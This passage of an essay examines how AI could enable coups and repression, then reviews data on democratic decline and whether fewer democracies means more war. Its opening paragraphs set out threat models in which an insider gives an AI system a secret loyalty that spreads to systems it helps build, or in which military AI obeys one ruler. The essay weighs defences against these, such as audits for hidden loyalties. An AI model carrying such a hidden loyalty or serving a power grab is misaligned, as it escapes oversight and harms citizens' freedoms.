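Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways in which AI could replace the accomplices. A head of state could openly order military systems to obey him alone. Someone at the company that builds a system could give it a secret loyalty, which it might then pass on to the systems it helps to build. Or a few people in a company or a government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for planning, hacking and weapons design.

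Each of these three routes to a coup has obstacles. An army that openly obeyed one man would alarm legislators and generals before it was ready to use. A secret loyalty built into an AI system would have to go undetected by other engineers and in testing. Exclusive access to advanced AI would help only until rivals caught up, which might be too soon for anyone to turn it into physical force. All three routes also need machines that can replace soldiers and officials, and armed drones have so far needed large human crews on the ground. These obstacles suggest that a coup of this kind isn't imminent, but they are less reassuring about the longer term because better AI would reduce most of them.

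Human soldiers don't reliably prevent coups. Conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973, but in 1961 French conscripts in Algeria helped defeat a revolt by refusing to follow the generals who led it. Machines could be more dependable if their makers built every military system to refuse illegal orders, because a plotter couldn't then search the army for units that would obey. But anyone who changed that one instruction would control the whole force. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want independent audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems. Buying from several suppliers would also help, because a plotter would then have to compromise more than one system.

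### Repression and resistance so far

AI already helps governments watch people. *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026), describes security services using AI to sift through messages, bank records, drone footage and location data much faster than officers could by hand. As the price of running models falls, poorer governments can afford this too. The average score for digital repression, which covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The United States, Argentina and Italy were among the countries where the score rose from a low level.

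Feldstein and Joshi also report that the number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91, but this is less informative than it seems because the average itself went up. The average score's rise of a third is more informative, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed. Governments can shut down the internet without AI, and leaders who have become more willing to repress people will use whatever tools they have. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big factor, which is plausible for surveillance and harder to establish for the rest.

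They also find that technology helps people resist. In Hungary, channels outside the state-controlled media and reporting on corruption helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters who organised on their phones forced their leaders from office.

These cases are encouraging, but they don't show that protest would work against an automated state. Phones and social media helped the protesters more than AI did. And Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in August 2024 after army commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The protesters might not have won without that refusal, and automation could remove soldiers' power to refuse.

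Measures of democracy mostly show decline. By V-Dem's count, the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than fifty years. Its score for the legislature's power to check the president fell by a third in one year, while its elections remained largely unaffected. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) records losses of political rights and civil liberties in 54 countries and gains in 35.

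The size of the decline depends on what one counts. According to Democracy Without Borders (2026), Freedom House found 106 electoral democracies in 2025, the same number as a year earlier and 19 more than V-Dem found. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Most of that fall comes from India, which has 1.4 billion people, so much of it depends on how researchers classify India.

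AI can't have started this decline, because it was under way well before governments had capable AI systems. It happened while governments still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so being needed protects citizens less than the pessimists' argument assumes. The earlier decline also makes it harder to tell what AI is adding.

### Fewer democracies, fewer peaceful pairs

A country that becomes an autocracy leaves every democratic pair it belonged to, so the number of democratic pairs falls proportionally faster than the number of democracies. If 30 of 90 democracies became autocracies, the number of democracies would fall by a third, while the number of democratic pairs would fall by more than half, from 4,005 to 1,770.

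| | 90 democracies | 60 democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of democracies | 4,005 | 1,770 |
| Mixed pairs | 8,100 | 7,200 |
| Pairs of autocracies | 4,005 | 7,140 |

The dyadic finding could still hold for all 1,770 remaining democratic pairs, but those pairs would make up only 11 per cent of the world's pairs of states, down from 25 per cent.

Mixed pairs, which have had the most conflict in many studies, become slightly rarer, because their number peaks when half of all states are democracies. This limits the increase in conflict. If each kind of pair had militarised disputes at the rates that Conconi and colleagues estimated, taking the lowest of their rates for democracies, total disputes would rise by only about 11 per cent. Those rates come from the past and may not hold for autocracies that no longer need their people.

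Counting pairs also gives every pair of countries equal weight, although most are too far apart or too weak to fight each other. The loss of one powerful democracy could matter more than the loss of thirty small ones. If the United States became an autocracy, V-Dem's 87 democracies would lose 86 of their 3,741 pairs, or about 2 per cent, but those 86 include its pairs with Canada, Mexico, Japan and most of NATO.

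### Do states fight more as they lose democracy?

Losing democracy may itself raise the risk of war, besides changing the number of pairs of democracies. In 1995 Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder reported that states changing regime were more likely to go to war than stable ones. The risk was greatest for states becoming more democratic, but it was also higher for those becoming more autocratic. In 1998 Michael Ward and Kristian Gleditsch found that moves towards democracy lowered the risk of war and that reversals raised it.

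The two studies reach different conclusions about democratisation, but both find that moving away from democracy is risky. Both are based on few wars, so a small group of cases can strongly affect the results. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson later showed that Mansfield and Snyder's evidence on incomplete democratisation depended heavily on wars around the break-up of the Ottoman Empire.

Conflict may also make states more autocratic, rather than the reverse. Gibler's work on borders suggests that a threat gives a government an excuse to silence its critics and concentrate power. The two effects are hard to separate in the case of India and Pakistan. V-Dem estimates that disputes between them have become more likely as Indian democracy has declined, but they also fought over Kargil in 1999, when both had elected governments, so India didn't have to become an autocracy for them to fight.

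The risk of war also depends on what kind of government replaces a democracy. In 2012 Jessica Weeks found that autocracies run by a civilian party, where other officials can restrain or remove the leader, were about as peaceful as democracies. Military rulers and dictators who faced no such officials started more conflicts. This makes AI a serious concern, because a leader who could govern through machines would need fewer officials as well as fewer citizens. If a small group with an automated army took over a democracy, the new regime might resemble a personal dictatorship more than a one-party state, and it would have no voters to object to its losses in war.

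A ruler whose state drew its wealth from machines might have less to gain from some kinds of conquest. In Fearon's model, a dictator invades his neighbour to tax its people, who would be worth little to such a ruler. Land, minerals, power stations and chip factories would still be worth taking. Gartzke thought that skills help protect rich countries from conquest. An economy that ran on machines would lose some of that protection, although chip factories are easy to wreck and hard to run without their suppliers and engineers.
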